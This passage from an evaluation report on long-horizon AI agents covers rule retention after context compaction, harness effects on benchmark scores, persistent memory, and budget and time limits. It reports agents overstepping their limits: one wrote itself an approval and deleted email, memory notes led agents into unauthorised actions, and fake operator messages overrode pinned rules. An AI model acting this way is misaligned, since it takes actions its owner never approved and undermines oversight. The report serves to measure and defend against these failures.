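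In a second set of continuations from the same summaries, the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Deletions fell to 13 in 100. The missing instruction was therefore part of the cause, but restoring it did not always stop the agent. In one case the agent wrote something like an approval for itself and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

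The delete tool moved messages to the bin, where a user could have restored them, so the damage was governance-irreversible in Khurdi's terms.

### Why one study finds 17% retention and another 81%

Rule retention is the share of active constraints that are still in the summary after compaction. Wang and colleagues measured it with 15 constraints, such as not opening files in a confidential folder. They added one constraint at a time to a long conversation, compacted the conversation, and had a model judge whether the summary still included the constraint. On average, 17% of the constraints were kept.

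Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of them were still in the next summary.

The gap is probably due mainly to the summarisers. Wang and colleagues' 17% is an average over eight compaction methods and three kinds of conversation. Two of the methods do not write summaries. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes words it classes as unimportant, and both lost almost every constraint. Four summarisers based on smaller downloadable models kept about 9% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini, with two different prompts, kept about 50%. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The weaker summarisers also lost most constraints when the instructions were more natural. None of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested on 126 constraints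 from real software issues kept more than 28.6%.

The conversations differed too. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats stitched together from many separate conversations, where a constraint is one remark among hundreds on other subjects. Wang and colleagues also normally put the constraint in the first message, where it was most likely to get lost, whereas users of a coding agent give instructions throughout a session. In one set of tool-using conversations, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the beginning, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

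The two studies also counted constraints differently. Over a third of the SWE-chat constraints described features the user wanted, which Wang and colleagues would mostly have treated as part of the task. Excluding these constraints would put retention in SWE-chat at about 74%, so this difference explains only a little of the gap. Salle and colleagues also counted a constraint as retained if the summary clearly implied it, whereas Wang and colleagues required a stated instruction.

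For the mailbox owner, the overall 81% is less useful than the figures for each kind of constraint. The SWE-chat summaries lost 6% of feature requirements, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of scope exclusions, which are things the agent must leave alone. Her ban on unapproved deletions is much closer to the last two kinds. Each figure also covers only one compaction, and her agent would probably go through several.

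### Why a benchmark score can hide the loss

After a compaction, an agent building a program can open its files to see what it was doing, and an agent filing invoices in a mailbox can check the folders to see which ones it has already filed. But the folders don't show that the agent was told not to delete messages. If that rule was only in the conversation and the summary omits it, the agent cannot recover it.

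Most long benchmarks therefore make compaction look harmless. They set one fixed goal at the start, keep the agent's work on disk, and have no user adding instructions along the way. The grader scores the finished work, which the agent can recover most easily after compaction.

Salle and colleagues rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average regardless of the number of compactions. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Anyone who saw only the original scores would have missed the violations. Longer runs have more compactions and also more time to break a rule, so the drop does not prove that compaction caused the violations.

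Training may have the same problem. Li and colleagues train their models to write summaries by rewarding them when the task succeeds, with no separate reward for the quality of the summary. If the grader doesn't check whether a rule was followed, leaving that rule out of the summary doesn't lower the model's reward.

### The same model under two harnesses

Context management can also change a score a lot when the agent is given no rules to forget. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores were published on the same day in September 2026.

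The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Each headline score is the best result for that harness, and the two come from different reasoning settings. With the same setting the gap is still large:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
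|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long. It scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of dropped messages. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability, though ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way. Both comparisons changed two things at once, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from compaction.

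Scores from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. A buyer who will use OpenAI's own context management may learn more from the score obtained with it. Neither score is evidence that the mailbox agent will remember the owner's rule, since the puzzle games have no user whose instructions must survive compaction.

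### Keeping a rule in force

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, instructing the summariser to preserve every constraint the user had set. On the stitched chats, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, which is still far too low. Stating a constraint more firmly or repeating it also helped only up to a point.

With pinning, the harness keeps a copy of the rule and reinserts it word for word after every compaction, so the rule doesn't depend on the summariser. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents did not become overcautious, completing 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% with the rule in an uncompacted history.

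Pinning works only if the harness can identify what to pin. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness added after the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation. It most often missed constraints on actions, such as the owner's rule about deletions, omitting about 12% of them. The harness must also keep the list up to date. If the owner later allows the agent to delete all advertisements from one shop, the agent will keep asking for permission until the harness changes the pinned rule.

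The reminder in the inbox experiment was similar to pinning, yet the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. It may have done worse than Chen's agents because it had more chances to break the rule. Chen's agents made a single decision immediately after the rule reappeared, while the inbox agent could go on for hundreds of turns after one reminder. The experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference too. Zero violations in a short test are therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow the rule throughout a long run.

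Later messages can also override a pinned rule. Chen inserted a recent fake operator message purporting to replace the pinned rules, and agents then broke those rules in 17% of runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this only to 10%. Genuine and fake instructions both reach the model as text in the same window, so it can't reliably tell them apart.

Some harnesses never summarise the system prompt, so a rule placed there survives. When Chen put the same rules in the system prompt, compaction did not increase violations. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rules came from the user, 45 when they were in a memory entry (information the agent has stored) and 33 when they were in a tool's output. But the developer usually writes the system prompt before the owner has said anything, so the owner's rules would still need pinning.

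Avoiding compaction doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can follow an old instruction much less reliably even while the instruction is still in its context window. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b two-choice questions that tested whether it would follow a constraint from the start of a long, uncompacted tool-using conversation. It chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 46% when it had never seen the constraint and about 98% when the constraint came right after a summary.

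The owner's rule about deletions is too important to depend on the model's memory. An approval gate outside the model, such as the separate deletion program described earlier, works the same way whatever the summary contains. But such gates can enforce only rules that a program can check. An instruction to leave messages about a family dispute unopened would be hard to enforce this way, so every summary would still have to include it.

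### What the mailbox benchmark should force and report

The benchmark has to trigger compaction, so the test mailbox should be large enough to do so several times at the threshold the owner's agent will use. A lower threshold would let the test use fewer tokens, but an agent that compacts every 50,000 tokens may behave differently from one that compacts every 900,000. The owner should state her rule once, in her first message, and the benchmark must not repeat it in a file or a tool description unless the real mailbox also repeats it.

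The test also needs to give the agent an opportunity to break the rule after a compaction. Otherwise, an agent that had forgotten the rule might pass because it never had a reason to delete anything. The simulated owner could, for example, write "carry on" when the agent has just listed 50 old advertisements for deletion. The harness should confirm from its log that the compaction came before this message. Some runs should also change a rule partway through, for instance by telling the agent to leave all messages from the accountant in the inbox, because a summary may keep the old rule and lose the correction.

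To find out whether a lost rule caused a violation, the benchmark can continue each run from the same point in three ways: with the summary as written, with the rule added to it, and with the rule removed. If the agent deletes messages equally often in all three, the summary is not the problem. Wang and colleagues use a related measure called effective retention:

ER = (c_compacted − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

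Here c_compacted is the share of tests in which the agent follows the constraint after an ordinary compaction, c_none is the share when it has never seen the constraint, and c_restated is the share when the constraint comes right after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b, with a summary prompt from Anthropic, the three values on the tool-using conversations were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%. The effective retention is therefore 24%, much lower than the raw 58.5%, because the agent would have chosen correctly almost half the time without any constraint.

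The benchmark should publish its score with the compaction method, the threshold, the model and prompt that write the summaries, and the number of compactions in each run. It should report rule retention separately for each kind of constraint and after each successive compaction, alongside violations per opportunity. It should also keep the summaries in the trajectory. In Yue's case, the summary would have shown whether compaction removed her instruction or the agent still had it and deleted her mail anyway.

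## What changes when an agent keeps memory between tasks?

Many agents have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and read in a later one. The mailbox agent might store a note that Anna is the accountant, a preference for filing receipts by year, a record of how it sorted last month's invoices, and a general procedure it worked out from several such records. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also count permissions, login credentials and lists of unfinished tasks as memory, because these can affect what the agent does next.

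The agent, or a separate program, writes entries to a memory store during or after a session. In later sessions it searches the store and adds the entries that best match the current task to the model's context. It should also update entries when circumstances change and delete those that no longer apply. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have concentrated on storing and retrieving information and paid less attention to correcting it, revoking it or undoing its effects.

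Memory saves the owner from repeating the same background information every week, but it makes the agent harder to test. The agent may solve task 5 only because of a note it made during task 2, so the two results are not independent. And by the time the agent uses an entry, a fact recorded there may no longer be true, or a permission recorded there may have expired.

### One note can change a hundred results

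Suppose the agent has to guess in its first session which of two people named Anna is the accountant, and it saves its guess to memory. Half the time it guesses correctly and then passes 90% of later tasks. When it guesses wrong, it passes 50%. Its average pass rate over many histories, each starting with an empty memory, is 70%, but in any single history of 100 later tasks it will pass about 90% or about 50%.

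An evaluator who ran one such history and treated the 100 results as independent would calculate a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The real standard deviation between histories is about 20 points. Adding more tasks to the same history barely reduces this uncertainty, because all the tasks depend on the same note. The evaluator needs more histories, each starting from an empty memory.

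To find out whether memory is worth having, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without it:

Gain from memory = S_carry − S_reset

S_carry is the score when the agent keeps its memory, and S_reset is the score when the harness clears it before every task. If S_reset is 75% in this example, keeping memory lowers the average score by 5 points, even though it would raise the score by 15 points for half of the owners.

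### Three ways to run the same tasks

| Protocol | What the score measures | Deployment claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reset memory before every task | How well the agent does each task on its own | The agent works with memory switched off, or for a new owner |
| Carry memory through a fixed sequence | How the agent does as it accumulates one particular history | The agent does work that always arrives in that order, such as a monthly closing of accounts |
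| Carry memory through shuffled sequences | The agent's average over many orders, and how much the order matters | The agent does work that arrives in an unpredictable order |

A reset has to clear every place where the agent could have saved notes, including ordinary files. With shuffled sequences, the harness starts each sequence with an empty memory and reports every sequence's score as well as the average.

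Some tasks have to stay in order because they depend on earlier ones. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 701 tasks, each with about seven dependent subtasks. For example, the agent might buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in another. Its memory starts each task empty and carries over between subtasks. Shuffling the subtasks would make some of them impossible. Similarly, the owner of the mailbox can't withdraw an approval before she has given it. A designer can keep such pairs in order and shuffle the other tasks.

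The amount of material between an event and the task that depends on it also matters. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, places tasks before the relevant events, immediately after them, and at the end of the timeline, after sessions on unrelated subjects. The earliest tasks are a control, since the agent has nothing relevant to remember. A drop in scores between the tasks immediately after the events and those at the end shows how much the agent loses as other material accumulates.

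An evaluator can also let the agent build up its memory, freeze that memory, and then test the agent on new tasks. The test tasks then no longer affect one another, though a mistake in the memory can still affect all of them. This method suits a claim about an agent that a company supplies with a memory that no longer changes.

### Errors that agents store and repeat

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as examples. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The researchers varied what the agent could add to its memory:

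| What the agent stores | Health-records agent | Driving agent | Network-security agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judges to be good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for the network-security agent. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent then stored the new output, which could mislead it again. The driving agent's performance improved immediately when the researchers replaced its stored outputs with correct ones.

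The last row of the table is a best case, because a deployed agent does not have the correct answers to check against. A benchmark that gives the agent a pass or fail result after each task may therefore overstate how much the agent will learn from experience once deployed.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared storing records of past runs with storing rules that the agent inferred from them. They used three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, they froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, the average success rate was 40.6% without memory between tasks, 49.0% with stored rules and 53.5% with stored records. It was 59.9% when the agent wrote fresh guidance from its records for each task and discarded the guidance afterwards.

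Memory helped on average, but it helped some models far more than others. On the household tasks, the agent built on Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 29.3% of cases without memory. Its success rate was about the same, 26.7%, when it stored its guidance for reuse, but rose to 54.7% when it discarded the guidance. The agent built on Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 92.7% of cases even with stored guidance, up from 70.4% without memory.

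Deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. Suppose the mailbox agent infers that messages with "offer" in the subject line are advertisements, and it files a client's job offer as one. If the owner deletes the rule but the record of that run remains, the agent may infer the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between old and new rules that fit this explanation, but they did not show that the old rules caused the new ones.

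### Remembering a fact and acting on it

In a recall test, the agent answers a question about something it stored, such as where the owner lives. In an action test, the agent gets a job it can do properly only by using that information without a reminder. Agents that score near the maximum on LoCoMo, a recall test based on long conversations, did badly on *MemoryArena*, an action test. No agent completed more than 12% of the shopping tasks, and none completed a group travel plan.

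Poor planning could account for some of those failures. He and colleagues do not include an agent without memory in their main results, so readers cannot tell from the low scores how much the memory contributed. A test can also be too hard to be informative. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several kinds of memory on the travel tasks with a small model, and the model earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the partial credit with every kind.

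The gap between recall and use is easier to see when both tests concern the same fact. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without saying so. A user says she lives in Seattle, for example, and months later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The researchers then asked three kinds of question: whether the old fact still held, a request that wrongly assumed it did, and a request that depended on the new fact but mentioned neither. In scenarios where both remarks concerned the same attribute, the scores were:

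| Model | Says the old fact is out of date | Rejects a request that assumes it | Uses the new fact unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% |

A test with only the first kind of question would have made both models look much safer than they were. *STALE* grades written answers, so even its third column shows only what a model would suggest to a user, not which tool calls it would make.

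Retrieval is one source of error. When the store holds both an old fact and its replacement, the two usually resemble the question equally well, so a retriever that ranks by similarity may return either. In *StaleBench* (2026), such a retriever returned the outdated version 53% of the time. A system can also retrieve the new fact and still answer wrongly. Chao and colleagues examined one memory system that retrieved the newer evidence for 67.8% of the requests that depended on it. In the cases where it had retrieved that evidence, it gave a wrong answer 78.6% of the time.

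Agents also fail to check things they could easily look up. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 service tasks, such as making reservations, that depend on earlier sessions. The most common failure was a missing tool call, usually one that would have checked the user's current situation, such as whether she still had a membership. The agents seemed to assume that nothing had changed since the last session. *Momento* requires the expected calls in the expected order, so some of these failures may have been harmless. But a membership can expire, so a check is worth requiring even when the old information happens to be right.

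A benchmark should report memory and task performance separately. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) does this by scoring questions about memory apart from tasks in which the agent uses tools or produces a document. Good recall can even be harmful when permissions expire, because an agent that remembers a lapsed approval is more likely to act on it than one that has forgotten it.

### Permissions that exist only in memory

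Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested what happens to permissions as an agent updates its notes. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's history and keeps notes on who may do what. A second model, the executor, sees only the notes and decides whether to carry out a purchase, a trade or a change to a computer system. The researchers check each decision against a hidden record of the real permissions. Before the test, they confirmed that the two models used as executors made no mistakes when the notes were correct.

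When the writers saw the whole history at once, they made few errors, and executors using their structured notes carried out 0.8% of the requests they should have refused. When the writers updated their notes session by session, as a deployed agent would, that rate rose to 27.7%. With free-text notes, it rose from 1.3% to 14.9%. Sometimes the writer mistook a colleague's passing remark for a new permission, and sometimes it failed to save a real change, which left an old permission in place.

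The researchers then took structured notes that wrongly permitted an action and replayed the same requests with corrected notes. The executors took the action in 99.0% of trials with the wrong notes and in 1 of 390 with the corrected ones. Replacing the executor with a more careful model would therefore help little, because it could not detect that the notes are wrong.

Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three sessions cut the rate from 27.7% to 4.3%, but the writer used up to three times as many input tokens. The errors could also soon return. In a smaller test on purchases, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading remark, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Another defence kept a permission only if every source cited for it had the authority to grant it. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate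 requests that went through also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%.

The histories were synthetic and deliberately tricky, so these rates do not predict how often a real agent would exceed its authority.

### Last week's approval

Suppose the mailbox agent listed 50 advertisements from a garden shop last Monday, and the owner approved deleting them. The agent deleted them and stored the note "Owner allows deletion of mail from the garden shop." At the weekend she bought a lawnmower there. Today the inbox holds 12 new messages from the shop: 11 advertisements and the receipt she needs for the guarantee. The agent finds its note and deletes all 12 messages, including the receipt.

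The agent retrieved the right note and followed it, but the note was wrong. The owner had approved deleting 50 particular messages, but the agent recorded permission to delete everything from that sender, so all 12 deletions were unauthorised. Even a correct note could have gone out of date. If the owner had allowed the agent to delete all the shop's mail and then changed her mind on Thursday, the agent might have failed to update the note, retrieved the old version, or read both versions and deleted the messages anyway.

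Resetting the agent's memory before today's session would hide the problem, because it would erase the note. Testing the sessions in sequence reveals the problem only if the receipt arrives after the approval. Once a test has produced the error, the evaluator can repeat today's session with different versions of the note, just as they can vary the summary after a compaction. Suppose the agent deletes the receipt in 40 of 100 runs with its own note, in 1 of 100 with a note that lists the 50 approved messages, and in 2 of 100 with no note. The wording of the agent's note is then almost certainly causing the deletions.

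The benchmark also needs sessions in which a stored permission is still valid, such as a standing permission to delete one shop's advertisements. Otherwise, an agent that ignored its memory and asked about every message would get a perfect score.

The separate deletion program described earlier would have saved the receipt if it had relied on its own log of approvals and not on the agent's notes. Because approvals can now outlast a session, the log should also record when each one expires.

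### Tracing an action to the entry behind it

Comparing deletions with the approval log can still miss a run that succeeded by luck. Suppose the owner approves deleting the 11 new advertisements this morning, and the agent deletes exactly those because of last week's note, without reading her new message. The result is correct, but following the same note next week could lose her a contract.

Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside actions should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them, and that existing evaluations cannot score this kind of control. They propose a test protocol that scores how an agent changes and repairs its stored information, as well as its answers. The mailbox benchmark could require the agent to cite a stored entry for every deletion, and count a deletion d as licensed under this condition:

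Licensed(d) ⇔ the owner granted the approval cited for d, it covers that message, and it was in force when the agent acted

The benchmark would then report the share of deletions that were licensed. In the lucky run, the agent would cite last week's approval, which does not cover the new messages, so none of the 11 deletions would count as licensed.

An agent that deletes a message can cite one memory entry but act because of another, so the evaluator should sometimes remove the cited entry and repeat the session to see whether the agent still deletes the message. If the owner discovers a bad note in the agent's memory three months after release, she can use the citations to list the deleted messages to look for in her backups.

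## How should limits on time, tokens and money be set?

The deployment claim gives the mailbox agent at most six hours and a fixed number of tokens per run. Just as a shorter limit can fail runs that would have succeeded in deployment, a limit of two days can pass runs that no owner would wait for. For a budget b, in whatever unit, the score is

S(b) = runs that succeed using no more than b / all runs

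A single published score is one point on this curve.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and shopping apps, and plotted how many tasks each model solved for less than a given amount of money. No model was best at every budget, and every curve flattened as the budget grew. Buyers with different budgets might therefore choose different models from the same results.

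*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved in August 2026. The agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check the proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

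The same run also accidentally shows what Astra could do with a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the intended $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. The agent disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but the researchers left that result out of the score. Astra therefore resolved 2 conjectures within $300 and 3 within about $545.

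The researchers also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different configurations. Across all attempts, Astra resolved 5 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for one $300 attempt at each conjecture. Costs varied widely even for a single conjecture. Six attempts at a conjecture about infinite graphs all succeeded, at costs from $47 to $271. Only two of them would have finished under a $100 limit, and four under a $200 limit.

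Using longer runs to estimate results under a lower limit assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under that limit. The Erdős agent could look up its remaining budget, and because of the pricing error it saw about $140 left when it had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it might have behaved differently if it had seen the right figure. If an agent can see its limit, the evaluator should run it separately at each limit.

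### What each limit does to an agent

An agent may run out of budget because its model responds slowly, because it checks its work thoroughly, or because it is stuck. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, describe stuck agents that reread the same files and repeat tool calls that have already failed. Different limits affect these agents differently:

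| Limit | Slow agent | Thorough agent | Stuck agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | No effect | Cuts it off, unless it does a lot in each step | Stops a loop, but not a single tool call that never returns |
| Tokens | No effect | Cuts it off | Stops a loop, but not a tool call that never returns |
| Money | Little effect | Cuts it off, sooner if the model is expensive | Stops a loop, sooner if the model is expensive |
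| Wall-clock time | Cuts it off | Cuts it off if the checks take long | Always stops it, but a fast agent may spend a lot first |
| Memory and processing power | No effect | May stop it if it uses heavy tools | Usually no effect |

Most benchmarks need more than one limit. Froger and colleagues allowed 200 steps and 16,000 tokens per response, and also stopped runs that overfilled the context window or ran out of time. When there are several limits, often only one of them ends the runs. In the Erdős attempts, Astra spent roughly $15 an hour, so $300 lasted about 20 hours and the 72-hour limit made no difference. A cheaper model might have run out of time before it ran out of money. A benchmark should therefore report which limit ended each run.

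Token limits are easy to reproduce because they don't change with prices. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens per attempt in tests on another set of open mathematical problems. But the same token limit can cost very different amounts depending on the model. At September 2025 prices, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

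Those prices come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, who spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, they identified the agents on the frontier, meaning that no other agent or mix of agents was more accurate for the same cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but in only one when they used dollars. Prices can also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, so a score per dollar should include the date of the prices used.

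Spending more did not reliably improve results. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a set of web tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, so the result shows only that more reasoning usually didn't help. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may benefit more from extra reasoning.

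### Memory and processing power

When an agent runs programs, its score depends partly on the machine that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends memory and processing power for each task. The engineers tried six resource settings and kept the harness and tasks the same.

At the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. At three times the recommended amount, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no cap, the error rate was 0.5% and the score was 6 percentage points higher than at the strictest setting. Most of this gain came from allowing more than three times the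 recommended amount, which let the agent install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

In one statistical task, some models first installed a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed far less memory. Raising the memory limit shifts the advantage from agents that write their own code to agents that install large packages, so the same two agents could rank differently on machines with different limits. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points.

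Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher amount at which the system shuts the container down. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two amounts differ by no more than chance would explain. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Repeated runs on the same setup can differ by that much too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

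### Where the time goes

The time a run takes has several parts:

Total time = model responses + tool calls + compaction + waiting for approval + provider delays

Benchmarks often measure these parts badly. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat their timings as representative of real use, because they ran so many agents at once that the model providers' rate limits may have slowed the agents down.

Compaction adds time because the agent usually has to wait for the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay while two small models read documents and answered questions about them. With a threshold of 16,000 tokens, the models compacted 15 times and spent 51% and 62% of the total time on it. With a threshold of 96,000 tokens, they compacted twice, which took 9% and 15% of the time. These shares are high partly because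 answering a short question takes little time. Each compaction took tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, eight compactions would add only four minutes to the mailbox agent's run.

Waiting for the owner could take far longer. One of the invented agents in the comparison of damage rates asked for approval 90 times per run. If the owner took four minutes to answer each request and the agent did nothing in the meantime, waiting for her would use up the six hours. A simulated owner who answers at once would hide this problem, so the benchmark should script realistic delays. The benchmark would then reward an agent that groups its requests or sorts another folder while it waits.

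### Tasks that need a clock

A slow agent may finish late but otherwise do just as well if its environment doesn't change while it thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls this kind of environment synchronous, and calls an environment real-time if it changes while the agent reasons. Some benchmarks are synchronous even though they simulate long periods. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind *Gaia2*, notes that time in VendingBench advances only when the agent acts, and that new events, such as purchases, arrive once every simulated morning.

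In *Gaia2*, the clock keeps running while the model writes. One task is to ask colleagues who should order a cab, then order one if nobody replies within three minutes. More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks and worse at those with deadlines:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Tasks that need many correct actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
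| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time GPT-5 took to respond, its score on the deadline tasks at the high setting rose from zero to 34.4%. GPT-5 could therefore do many of the tasks, but was too slow to meet the deadlines.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested agents on 50 web tasks and games, such as winning an auction before it closes. They used three kinds of clock. The paused clock stops while the model thinks, and the wall clock runs in real time. The token clock advances by

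Δt = n / κ

where n is the number of tokens the model writes before acting and κ is 64 tokens per second. A model that writes 640 tokens therefore acts ten seconds later, however fast its provider's computers are. With high reasoning effort, the success rates were:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

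When the clock was paused, more reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared, but when it was running, the effect was mixed. The token clock is useful for comparing models, but a buyer needs wall-clock results for the provider and settings she will use. Some of the deadlines may be harsher than in ordinary use, since human participants completed only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

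Letting the environment keep running while a model reasons can also reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses between given actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the game paused while it responded. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents moving around a simulated space with other moving actors. The model with the fewest collisions when the simulator froze during its reasoning was not the safest when the simulator kept running.

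An agent needs to be timed when it deletes messages from active conversations, but not when it sorts old newsletters. Pan and colleagues distinguish the time a model takes to respond from the age of its action, which is the time between observing the environment and changing it. Suppose the agent reads a conversation at 10:00 and within seconds proposes deleting it. A client replies at noon, and the owner approves the deletion at 14:00. The deletion is then based on information that is four hours old and doesn't include the client's reply.

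### What a success costs

Froger and colleagues suggest judging agents by their success rate per dollar. This works if a failed run costs nothing beyond the run itself, but somebody usually has to check the work and repair the damage. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) also counts the cost of test machines, rework and incidents. It cites a finding from Google that getting an average code change through review takes its author about an hour of active work.

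If a run costs c, reviewing it costs r, cleaning up after a failure costs f, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then

Cost per success = (c + r + (1 − p) × f) / p

Take two new invented agents. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time at $4 a run, and agent B succeeds 75% of the time at $12. Review costs $10 and cleaning up a failure costs $30:

A: (4 + 10 + 0.40 × 30) / 0.60 = $43.33

B: (12 + 10 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = $39.33

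Agent B is cheaper, although each of its runs costs three times as much. If failures cost nothing to clean up, A is cheaper, at $23.33 compared with $29.33 for B. The two agents cost the same when a clean-up costs $18. A would look 2.4 times as good as B if they were compared only on success rate per dollar.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every failure and that the average clean-up cost includes rare disasters. If one failure in 20 destroys a contract worth $500, that adds $25 to the average. The formula also assumes that the buyer has many similar tasks and only needs some of them to succeed. The mailbox owner has one mailbox, so someone has to finish the job if the agent fails. If that costs her $50 on top of the clean-up, the expected cost of a sorted mailbox is $46 with agent A and $42 with agent B.

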